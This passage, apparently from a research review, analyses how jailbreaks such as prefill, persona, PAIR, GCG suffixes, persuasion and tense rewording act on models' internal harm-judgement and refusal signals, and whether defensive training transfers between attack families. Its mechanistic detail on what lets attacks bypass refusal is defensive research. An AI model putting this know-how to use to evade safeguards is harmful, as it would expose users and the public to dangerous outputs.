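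Success rates differed greatly between attacks in Kirch's data. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the median attack succeeded 10% of the time and the best one more than 60%. The researchers balanced successes and failures over each dataset but not within each attack, so a probe could still predict success by recognising the attack. The probes' poor transfer could therefore reflect differences between prompts that don't affect whether an attack succeeds.

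A second experiment points towards a more general process. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to guide changes to the activations, and tested these changes on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. The most effective changes nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and changes in the other direction reduced it. So information learned from jailbreaks gave some control over plain requests, as one would expect if jailbreaks and plain requests both lead to a choice between refusing and complying. Kirch and colleagues also accept that universal features might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

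Ball's result shows that one intervention can stop many attacks, and Kirch's shows that a predictor trained on some attacks often fails on others. Both can be true if the attacks differ before the point where the intervention acts.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

To find where attacks differ, Zhao and colleagues separated two signals that earlier work had often treated as one. A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that the user doesn't write. In three open models, the team compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token.

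At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it would answer resembled those of harmful requests it would refuse. At the end of the formatting, they resembled those of harmless requests it would answer. The representations mainly reflected harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. Removing the formatting tokens reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 96% to 59%.

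Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to the question of whether a request could cause harm. Adding a direction should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if it makes the model judge the request more harmful, but should leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

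Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". A single mechanism couldn't easily explain both results. This is good evidence that judging harm and refusing are separate steps, even if a model has only one output stage for refusal.

Zhao and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak. Optimised suffixes and stock templates often weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless. The researchers also built a guard that flags a prompt if the model's activation at the end of the request is closer to the typical activation for harmful requests than to that for harmless ones. The table shows how many successful jailbreaks the guard caught.

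| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% | 53.5% |

The guard missed many persuasive prompts but caught almost all suffix attacks. Neither persuasive prompts nor templates always worked the same way, though. Some persuasive prompts succeeded even though the model still judged them harmful. With templates, both Llama models still judged the prompts harmful, but Qwen2's judgement changed about half the time. The same attack may therefore act on different internal states in different models.

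Fine-tuning also seems to act after the model has judged whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to answer new harmful requests, but its judgement of their harmfulness hardly changed.

An even clearer case is a *prefill* attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. In a transformer, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing in the reply can change the activations at the prompt's tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that prefilling cut Phi-3-medium-14B's refusals from 100% to 15% in one test. The model still represented the request as harmful exactly as before, and a probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

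*HARC* (2026) reports that three attacks had different effects on the model's harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt. A persona attack lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. An attack that hides the request in code lowered both. PAIR, in which other language models repeatedly rewrite the request, lowered the harm signal, but the refusal signal stayed active. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which refusal depends only on a judgement of harm. Something else must be able to activate the refusal signal, perhaps the kind of surface cue that makes models refuse harmless requests.

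Most of these findings come from reading signals without changing them. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that did change them, by copying the output of selected attention heads at layer 15 of a Llama model between runs on two versions of a roleplay prompt. Across 128 such pairs, copying in one direction cut harmful compliance by 55.5 percentage points and raised refusals by 60.2 points. Copying in the other direction raised harmful compliance by only 17.2 points. The heads clearly influence refusal, but they seem to carry only part of what makes the more effective prompt work. It is unclear whether they act through the link between recognising harm and refusing.

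### Signals for refusal and agreement

A jailbreak can also succeed without weakening the refusal signal if something else outweighs it. In *JailbreakScope* (the later version of *JailbreakLens*), He, Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that favour a refusal word, such as "Sorry", or an agreement word, such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head at layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one at layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active each was under seven attacks. For the refusal head, a score of 1 is its normal level on harmful requests. For the agreement head, it is the normal level on safe requests.

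| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by other models (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Request recast as code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Request rewritten inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.76 | 0.02 |
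| Mutated templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He et al. report that jailbreaks both suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but their figures look more varied. Optimised suffixes and PAIR raised the agreement head and left the refusal head fully active. Evolved prompts and mutated templates mainly suppressed the refusal head. The other three attacks did both.

The pattern also depends on the model. Mutated templates reduced the refusal head's score to 0.28 in Llama 2 7B, but left it at 0.87 in Llama 3 8B and about 1 in Vicuna 7B. These scores measure a head's direct contribution to the choice between two words, so they don't show that the head determines whether the model refuses. They do suggest that the seven attacks don't all affect the same components in the same way.

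Zhao's finding that suffix attacks weaken the refusal signal may not contradict this, because the measures differ. Zhao's score is an activation's similarity to those from requests the model refused, minus its similarity to those from requests it accepted. A stronger agreement signal would lower this score even if the refusal head stayed just as active.

Another proposal is that a jailbreak leaves the safety features active and sends the computation around them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs in Llama 2 7B for 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a benign request and an attack. They measured "path rerouting", the average change in strength along the 20 strongest paths in the benign graph. Path rerouting correlated with attack success (r = 0.46), but the number of suppressed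 features did not.

Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.72. A larger test with 500 pairs couldn't check the result because the benign and harmful prompts in those pairs were about unrelated topics. Their graphs shared almost no paths, so the rerouting score was zero every time.

Using benign requests as the baseline is a more serious problem for the claim about safety features. The model had no reason to refuse these requests, so the features active on them are mostly not refusal features. Finding that the attack suppressed few of these features doesn't show that refusal features stayed active during it. The graphs also covered at most the first ten layers, while the refusal and agreement heads that He found in the same model are at layers 21 and 26.

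Wagle and colleagues also removed the three features that each successful attack had activated most strongly, and all four attacks still worked. The researchers suggest that the effect is spread over many features. This is possible, but the removed features accounted for only about 15% of the newly active total, and they were chosen by strength, not by their effect on the answer. The study makes rerouting a reasonable hypothesis, but it is too small and its baseline too indirect to support that hypothesis strongly.

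### Recognise, decide, refuse

Most of the evidence fits a picture with three stages. The model recognises that a request is harmful, decides to refuse by turning that judgement into a refusal signal, and then refuses if the signal is stronger than the pull to comply. In symbols, it refuses when

g × h > a

where h is the harm judgement, g is the strength of the link from judgement to refusal signal, and a is the pull to comply. Suppose a plain harmful request has h = 8, g = 1 and a = 4. The refusal signal is 8, so the model refuses. A jailbreak can succeed by lowering h, lowering g or raising a.

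Now consider four fixes. The first restores the harm judgement to 8. The second restores the link to 1. The third is a guard that blocks any request with h above 5, whatever the model would have done. The fourth adds 2 to the refusal signal on every request. In this invented example, they have the following effects:

| What the jailbreak changes | h | g | a | Restore judgement | Restore link | Guard on judgement | General push |
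|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm judgement | 3 | 1 | 4 | stops it | no effect | no effect | stops it |
| Link to refusal | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | no effect | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Pull to comply | 8 | 1 | 9 | no effect | no effect | stops it | stops it |
| Judgement and link | 3 | 0.4 | 4 | not enough | not enough | no effect | not enough |

The general push stops the first three jailbreaks, even though each changes something different. Ball's jailbreak vectors may have worked in a similar way. A probe trained on the first two jailbreaks could easily fail on the third, as Kirch's probes often did on new attacks. The guard behaves like Zhao's, which caught most suffix attacks but missed many persuasive prompts.

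The push can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the other columns don't show. A harmless request that merely sounds dangerous might also have h = 3, g = 1 and a = 4. The model answers it normally but refuses it after the push, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. This request is identical to the successfully disguised one at the later stages, so a fix there that stops the disguised request will also refuse the harmless one, and only better recognition can separate them.

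The last row shows why an attack that acts on two stages, like the code-based attack in *HARC*, may survive fixes that work on single-stage attacks. Restoring only the judgement gives a refusal signal of 3.2, and restoring only the link gives 3, both below the pull of 4. Someone who saw each fix fail might wrongly conclude that the attack acted on neither stage.

Wei's two causes don't match these stages one to one. Competing objectives could mean a stronger pull to comply or a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing. Mismatched generalisation could mean that the model doesn't recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, or that it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Harmful requests in different languages produce one or the other of these last two failures, depending on how much training data the language has. Two jailbreaks with the same cause in Wei's sense may therefore need different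 fixes.

The staged picture gives more specific predictions about which fixes will transfer:

- Better recognition of harm in persuasive prompts should help with other disguises that change the harm judgement, but not with prefill attacks. It may not extend to every subject either, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike.
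- A stronger link should help against persona attacks that leave the harm judgement intact. It should do little against persuasive prompts that have changed the judgement.
- A fix that lets the model refuse even after it has begun to agree should transfer from prefill attacks to optimised suffixes, at least in Llama 2 7B. The two look very different, but the optimiser searches for suffixes that make a reply open with agreement, and the refusal head stays active under them.
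- A guard that reads the harm judgement at the end of the prompt should work as well under a prefill attack as without one, because the attack can't change that reading.

The third prediction is perhaps the most useful test, because if it holds, a fix will transfer between attacks that look different. These predictions apply to fixes that change only the intended stage. Whether training can produce such a narrow change is a separate question.

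A more direct test would be to copy the model's internal state at the end of the plain request into runs with persuasive prompts that lower the harm judgement and runs with persona prompts that don't. If the stages are real and the copied state transfers only the harm judgement, the model should start to refuse the persuasive prompts but still comply with the persona ones. If it refuses both, either the copied state carries more than a judgement of harm or the two attacks have more in common than the signals suggest.

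The model continues to process the request while it answers. According to *HARC*, the harm and refusal signals both recovered strongly once the model had begun to answer under the persona attack and PAIR, even though the two attacks had affected different signals at the end of the prompt. The recovery came too late to change the answer. Under the code-based attack, the signals were only moderate during the answer.

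The recovered signals may only be a response to the harmful text that the model has just written. In that case they don't help to produce the harmful answer, so they aren't a stage that the attacks share. A developer could still use a monitor that reads these signals to interrupt both the persona attack and PAIR. The monitor would be less effective against the code-based attack, whose answers produce weaker signals.

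## Does training against one kind of attack protect against others?

A developer can measure transfer without looking inside the model by training a fix on some attack families and comparing the attack success rate on held-out families before and after. The result is informative only if the held-out attacks really differ from the training ones, and the usual division into families doesn't guarantee that.

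### An early warning from image classifiers

An attacker can fool an image classifier with tiny changes to every pixel or large changes to a few. Tramèr and Boneh noted that training against one type of change doesn't guarantee protection against another and sometimes makes the classifier more vulnerable to it. They also proved that a trade-off between resisting different types of change must exist in a simple statistical setting.

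Suppose a classifier can rely on one pixel that usually reveals the right label, or on many pixels that each give a weak hint. Tiny changes to every pixel can reverse the weak hints but barely alter the strong pixel, so training against such changes teaches the classifier to rely on the strong pixel. An attacker can then fool it by making a large change to that pixel. A chat model could become vulnerable in a similar way if training against one attack made it depend on a cue that another attack removes.

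### Training on plain harmful requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear case of transfer in language models. Its method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the attention heads while the model reads the prompt. The team trained it on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples in each of five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and tested it on nine types of harmful prompt.

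In the main experiment, the harmful examples were a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and suffixes optimised by a method called GCG. The models then rejected 96.6% of harmful prompts on average. When all 15 harmful examples were plain requests with no jailbreak attached, the models rejected 96.4%.

The undefended models already rejected 71% of the prompts, so these figures overstate the fix's effect. The table below shows attack success rates, calculated from the published results and averaged over the five models. The last row combines GCG with five other attacks that use gradients to search for an effective string.

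| Tested on | No fix | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 42.8% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Rewriting by other models (PAIR) | 51.1% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Six gradient-based attacks | 25.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Training on plain requests cut the success rate of each of the three kinds of jailbreak by 87% or 88%, though the training data contained none of them. Training on human-written jailbreaks did even better, and protected against gradient-based attacks almost as well as training on GCG itself. Training on GCG transferred less well, with human-written jailbreaks and PAIR still succeeding 6% to 8% of the time.

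One possible explanation is that the fix strengthened the link between recognising harm and refusing, but Obidov and colleagues didn't measure the signals for either. The undefended models also answered about one in ten plain harmful requests, so they may have had more to learn from plain examples than a model that already refuses nearly all such requests.

Adding an attack to the training data didn't always help against that attack. DeepSeek 7B rejected 93% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but only 73% after training on a mixture that included human-written jailbreaks. The mixture had just five harmful examples of each type, so the choice of examples may have mattered as much as the choice of types.

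### Checking for general refusal and for an attacker's response

After training on plain requests, the models still answered most harmless questions with alarming wording. Their average refusal rate on these questions rose from 8.6% to 10.3%. In contrast, after ordinary safety fine-tuning on the 30 examples from the mixed set, the models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless requests.

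Training can also damage a model in a way that resembles negative transfer. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 28% to 2%, but that of GCG attacks rose from 9% to 22%, even though the training data included both. The model's score on a four-option knowledge test also fell to about chance. General damage is therefore a more likely explanation for the GCG increase than a conflict between defending against the two attacks.

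The table also leaves out attackers who respond to the fix. Obidov and colleagues therefore ran GCG and PAIR again, this time directly against models trained on plain requests. Together the two attacks had succeeded 41% of the time before the fix and 5% after it. When adapted to the trained models, they succeeded 15% of the time. On Llama 3.1, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 29% against the undefended model.

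The estimated transfer is 0.87 for prompts already in circulation, but it falls to 0.64 when an attacker can search for a new prompt to get past this particular fix.

### Fixes that left one attack open

Coalson and Hong (2026) provide less encouraging evidence in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They propose training a model to refuse in several independent ways, but their results for existing methods are more useful here. They tested each method against six attacks on five models.

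One of these methods is embedding-space adversarial training. A model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. This training makes small harmful changes to the embeddings and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Making these changes is much faster than searching for jailbreak prompts. Another method, augmented refusal training, uses examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal.

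The table gives attack success rates for the three models with the most uneven results. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and FlipAttack disguises a request by changing its word order.

| Model and extra training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Human-written | Persuasion | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 58.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, embedding-space | 19.5% | 0% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
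| Llama 2 7B, augmented refusal | 3.5% | 0% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 40.0% | 81.0% | 32.0% | 47.1% | 2.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, embedding-space | 6.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, augmented refusal | 23.5% | 64.5% | 31.5% | 33.0% | 2.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 46.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, embedding-space | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
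| Qwen2.5 14B, augmented refusal | 43.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

In the other two models, neither method left any attack above 15.5%.

Embedding-space training of Llama 2 cut GCG's success rate by two thirds, but PAIR's rose from 11% to 31%. With 200 requests, that rise is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests, though PAIR's own search also involves chance. A general drop in willingness to refuse doesn't explain it either, because the trained model had become more cautious. It complied with only 20% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 72% before.

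Perhaps the training taught Llama 2 to react to alarming wording, which PAIR can rewrite. This would resemble the image classifier that learned to rely on one strong pixel. PAIR was also the most successful attack on all five models after embedding-space training, as it was after latent adversarial training, a related method that disturbs internal activations. But it succeeded only 3.5% of the time on Qwen, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

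### A prediction about suffixes

The internal evidence suggests that a fix that lets Llama 2 7B refuse after it has begun to agree should also work against optimised suffixes. The results for augmented refusal training are relevant to this prediction.

Augmented refusal training teaches this kind of recovery, and it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 58% to 3.5%. This fits the prediction, but the training also lowered compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 72% to 30%. Part of the fall in GCG's success may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general. The result for PAIR is harder to explain, because its success rate hardly changed even though it, like GCG's suffixes, had left Llama 2's refusal signal active.

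In Qwen, the same training reduced GCG's success rate only from 46% to 43%, although it reduced every other attack's to 10% or less. GCG's optimised suffixes may work differently in Qwen, or the training may have taught Qwen a narrower kind of recovery. A prediction based on one model's internals evidently needs to be checked again in the next model.

The Gemma 2 9B result is hard to interpret as a failure of transfer, because the training seems to have done little to this model's refusals in general. FlipAttack stayed at 82%, persuasion at 2.9%, and compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous at 100%. To conclude that FlipAttack uses a different process from the training examples, one would first need to know that the fix had worked on those examples.

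The six attacks also weren't equally demanding. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR directly against each trained model, but the other three used fixed templates or rewrote requests without feedback from the model. A low figure for one of those three shows that the model resists existing prompts, but an attacker who adapted them might do better.

### A change of tense

Protection sometimes fails to transfer even when the change to a request is much smaller. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had a language model reword harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly, but 88% when the attacker could try up to 20 rewordings, though some of that increase comes from the extra tries. The attack also worked on R2D2, a model trained specifically against GCG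 suffixes.

Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense, so a classification that put both under "change of tense" would combine a stronger attack with a weaker one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat historical questions as more benign, which is reasonable for most questions about history. If so, the attack changes whether the model judges a request to be harmful, and making the model refuse more reliably when it does judge a request harmful wouldn't help much.

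GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense when its fine-tuning data included examples of them, so the gap was easy to close once it was known. This doesn't count as transfer, because the fix used examples of the same attack it had to block. It shows that the model could learn to refuse these requests and that its original refusal training hadn't taught it to.

### Input and output classifiers

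Developers can also leave the chat model unchanged and train a separate classifier to screen its inputs or outputs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly an input classifier could learn to block a new kind of jailbreak. They used a language model to generate many variations of each observed jailbreak, then fine-tuned the classifier on them.

After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the best classifier cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on further examples of those strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on unseen variants. If attacks had originally succeeded 48% of the time, these factors would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%. The second rate is still good, but it is 16 times the first. The variants were also related to attacks the classifier had seen, so an entirely new kind of attack would be a harder test.

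Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are built from a description of the content to block instead of a list of attacks. Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had language models generate training examples from them. In more than 3,000 hours of testing on an early version, no one found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. But in a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

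An output classifier works outside the model and checks the answer, whichever route produced it. It gives weaker protection when a prompt also changes the form of the answer.

Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), responds to this problem with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. The earlier output classifier judged the answer on its own, so a harmful answer could look harmless if its meaning depended on the prompt.

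### What a family of attacks has in common

Whether any of these tests counts as held-out depends on how the researcher divides up the attacks. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) criticized many classifications as ad hoc and sorted jailbreaks by linguistic level, from spelling up to the way a request uses context. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) put 17 methods into six categories, mostly according to how the attacker generates the prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorted jailbreaks by the weakness in training that they supposedly exploit.

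An attack can count as new under one of these schemes but not under another. *JailbreakRadar* puts human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN in separate categories, classing AutoDAN as heuristic, but AutoDAN works by modifying existing jailbreak prompts. If a developer trained on human-written jailbreaks and held out AutoDAN for testing, the test prompts would belong to a different category but might share much of their wording with the training prompts.

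MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to make the sorting more systematic. It classifies single-turn jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower groups called leaves. MLCommons (2026) calls the scheme "mechanism-first", meaning that it sorts attacks by how prompts manipulate a model's behaviour while it runs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the classification, but its testers see only prompts and answers, so "mechanism" here means something closer to a technique for writing prompts than to a causal process inside the model.

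The rules also assign each attack to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. This makes attacks easier to count and results easier to reproduce. But if a prompt that uses role-play and also encodes its request is classed as role-play, a developer can hold out the whole encoding category and still have encoded requests in her training data. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) instead allows several labels for one conversation, because attackers often combine techniques. Its labels make such overlap easier to find, though they too describe linguistic and strategic features, not internal ones.

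Some MLCommons categories may also combine attacks that work differently inside a model. *PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, compares its scheme with that of MLCommons and would split one MLCommons category that contains both paraphrases and adversarial triggers, which can be meaningless strings. The evidence from inside models is a reason to separate them, because optimised suffixes often leave the model's judgement of harm intact, while persuasive rewording sometimes changes it. MLCommons also lists a prefill attack among its wrappers, although most wrappers change how the model processes the prompt and prefilling doesn't.

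Conversely, two categories of attack may work through the same process in the model. If researchers train against one and test on the other, transfer can then look wider than it is. Better definitions of prompt techniques won't fix this, because whether two attacks share a process depends on what happens after the model receives the prompt.

### Attacks that were already failing

A fix can't show much transfer to an attack that already rarely worked. Maple and colleagues applied eleven attacks to 264 harmful requests in eight open-weight models. Plain requests led to unsafe answers 11.1% of the time, and attacks raised this rate to 18.7% overall. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for wrappers, which put the request inside a structured format. It was only 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding, direct instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of text perturbation.

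For the weaker categories, a developer would have to detect a reduction in an effect of only a few percentage points. Maple and colleagues note that a model may answer an encoded request harmlessly because it can't decode it, so the low rate for encoding may not reflect safety training. If that is the reason, a more capable model could be more vulnerable unless its safety training covered the encoded form.

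Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. This may be because they recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it asks for. Such a fix would transfer to any attack with a similar style but fail on one that looked like an ordinary request. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak format would help to show whether this is happening. If a model gives a cake recipe when asked plainly but refuses when the request is in that format, it has probably learned to recognise the format.

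Small differences on the benchmark are hard to trust because its judge makes many errors. On 859 answers with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't both hold in the main results, because together they would make at least 37.9% of all answers appear unsafe, and the reported total was only 18.7%. Presumably the labelled set contained more difficult cases. If the judge's errors depend so strongly on the type of answer, they may also differ between attack categories and could account for part of an apparent difference in robustness.

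### Counting independent attacks

If ten types of attack tend to succeed and fail together, a report that a fix blocks all ten may be closer to two or three pieces of evidence than to ten.

Suppose a fix's transfer to each of k attack types varies around some typical value by the same amount, and any two types have a correlation of ρ. The average over all k types is then as uncertain as the average over

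k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent types. With ten types and a correlation of 0.4, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 2.2. With a correlation of 0.25, it is 3.1. Adding more attacks of the same sort helps surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.4, fifty types are worth only 2.4 independent ones, and no number of types would be worth more than 2.5.

Running more prompts of each type doesn't solve this either, because it gives a more exact average for the types tested without making that average a better guide to a new type. Suppose transfer varies between types with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if a researcher measures ten types perfectly, their average has a standard error of 6.3 points if the types are independent, and 13.6 points if the correlation between them is 0.4.

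In Coalson and Hong's results for five undefended models, AutoDAN succeeds 3%, 0%, 90%, 81% and 19% of the time, and human-written jailbreaks succeed 1%, 3%, 39%, 47% and 11% of the time. The correlation between the two is 0.98, compared with 0.37 between AutoDAN and GCG. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and these correlations are across models, whereas the formula needs correlations across fixes. Still, counting AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks as two independent tests would be rash.

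The main experiment in *AttentionSwitch* has a similar problem. It tests six attack types that were absent from training, but five of them are gradient-based, like GCG, which was in training. The sixth is PAIR. If results for the five always rose and fell together, the six would count as only about 1.4 independent types, because those five make up five sixths of the average.

Grouping related attacks and averaging over the groups gives a rough check on how much their overlap matters. For the fix trained only on plain requests, attack success averages 3.9% over all eight types of jailbreak. Giving equal weight to gradient-based attacks, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR raises the average to 5.0%. The fix still looks good on the attacks tested, so the overlap here affects confidence in the result more than the result itself.

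### Splitting attacks by process

A more demanding test would use what is known about the model's internals to choose which attacks to train on and which to hold out. If suffixes and templates leave a model's judgement of harm intact but persuasive prompts lower it, a developer could train on suffixes and templates and hold out persuasive prompts. If the fix also stops the persuasive prompts without making the model refuse more harmless ones, it has probably done more than strengthen the link from harm to refusal. The developer could then compare this result with an easier split, in which the held-out attack also leaves the harm judgement intact. If transfer depends on which internal stage an attack affects, the fix should transfer better on the easier split, even if the attacks in the harder split look more alike.

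Nguyen and colleagues found that training methods change how models compute refusal, so a split of the attacks may suit one model but not another. The developer would have to choose the split again for each model, ideally before building the fix. She can also base it on behaviour alone, by applying several unrelated fixes and grouping the attacks that the same fixes block. This would reveal less about the cause, but it requires no access to activations, so outside testers could do it with a closed model if its developer let them run the fixes.

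## Why can a behaviour return after the component behind it is removed?

Some fixes remove something from a model, such as an attention head that contributes to a harmful answer, or knowledge of how to make a weapon. The behaviour may then survive almost unchanged, or disappear and come back later. In the imaginary model with two states P and Q, it survived because either state alone could produce a harmful answer. Researchers have found similar effects in real models, though mostly on harmless tasks where the model has to choose a single word.

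### Measuring compensation

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the logit of one token, usually the right answer.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and a researcher ablates it. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. But later components now read a different total, so their outputs may change too. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the difference is called *self-repair*:

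self-repair = direct effect lost − fall in the final logit = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses these numbers to illustrate the measure. Someone who looked only at the fall of 0.2 would underestimate how much the head normally contributes. Self-repair can exceed the direct effect, in which case the ablation makes the right answer more likely.

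### The Hydra effect and imperfect repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs it had produced on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

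Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, also changed. They normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was greatest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

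Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. In one model, the ten neurons that repaired most differed so much between tokens that no neuron was among them for more than 16% of the tokens examined. A removal that works on one route might therefore be less effective on another, where different neurons compensate for more of the loss.

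Some self-repair doesn't require any later component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's length. Removing a head often makes the total shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits get larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the smaller divisor raises this by 2%, to 9.69, the logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5. By a rough measure, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

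Another source of self-repair is *erasure*, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the first, the second stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no component has taken over the first one's function.

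### A standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in much apparent repair, the compensating components already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and ablation only releases that opposition.

The researchers tested this on four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail, and recorded the core's activation on both. They could then set the core to any dose on a scale where +1 is its normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. Ordinary ablation also sets the core to a point on this scale, but the point is different for each prompt.

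At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported or opposed the correct verdict. They found that this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

A component with a negative slope γ is a *counterweight*. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −1. At the normal dose of +1, the component contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An ablation that brings the dose to 0 raises the contribution to 0.2. The component appears to have compensated by adding a full unit of support, but its rule, own + γ × dose, hasn't changed.

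The shape of the response should distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. The backup's contribution would stay flat as the core's signal weakened, then rise once the signal fell below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the responses at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

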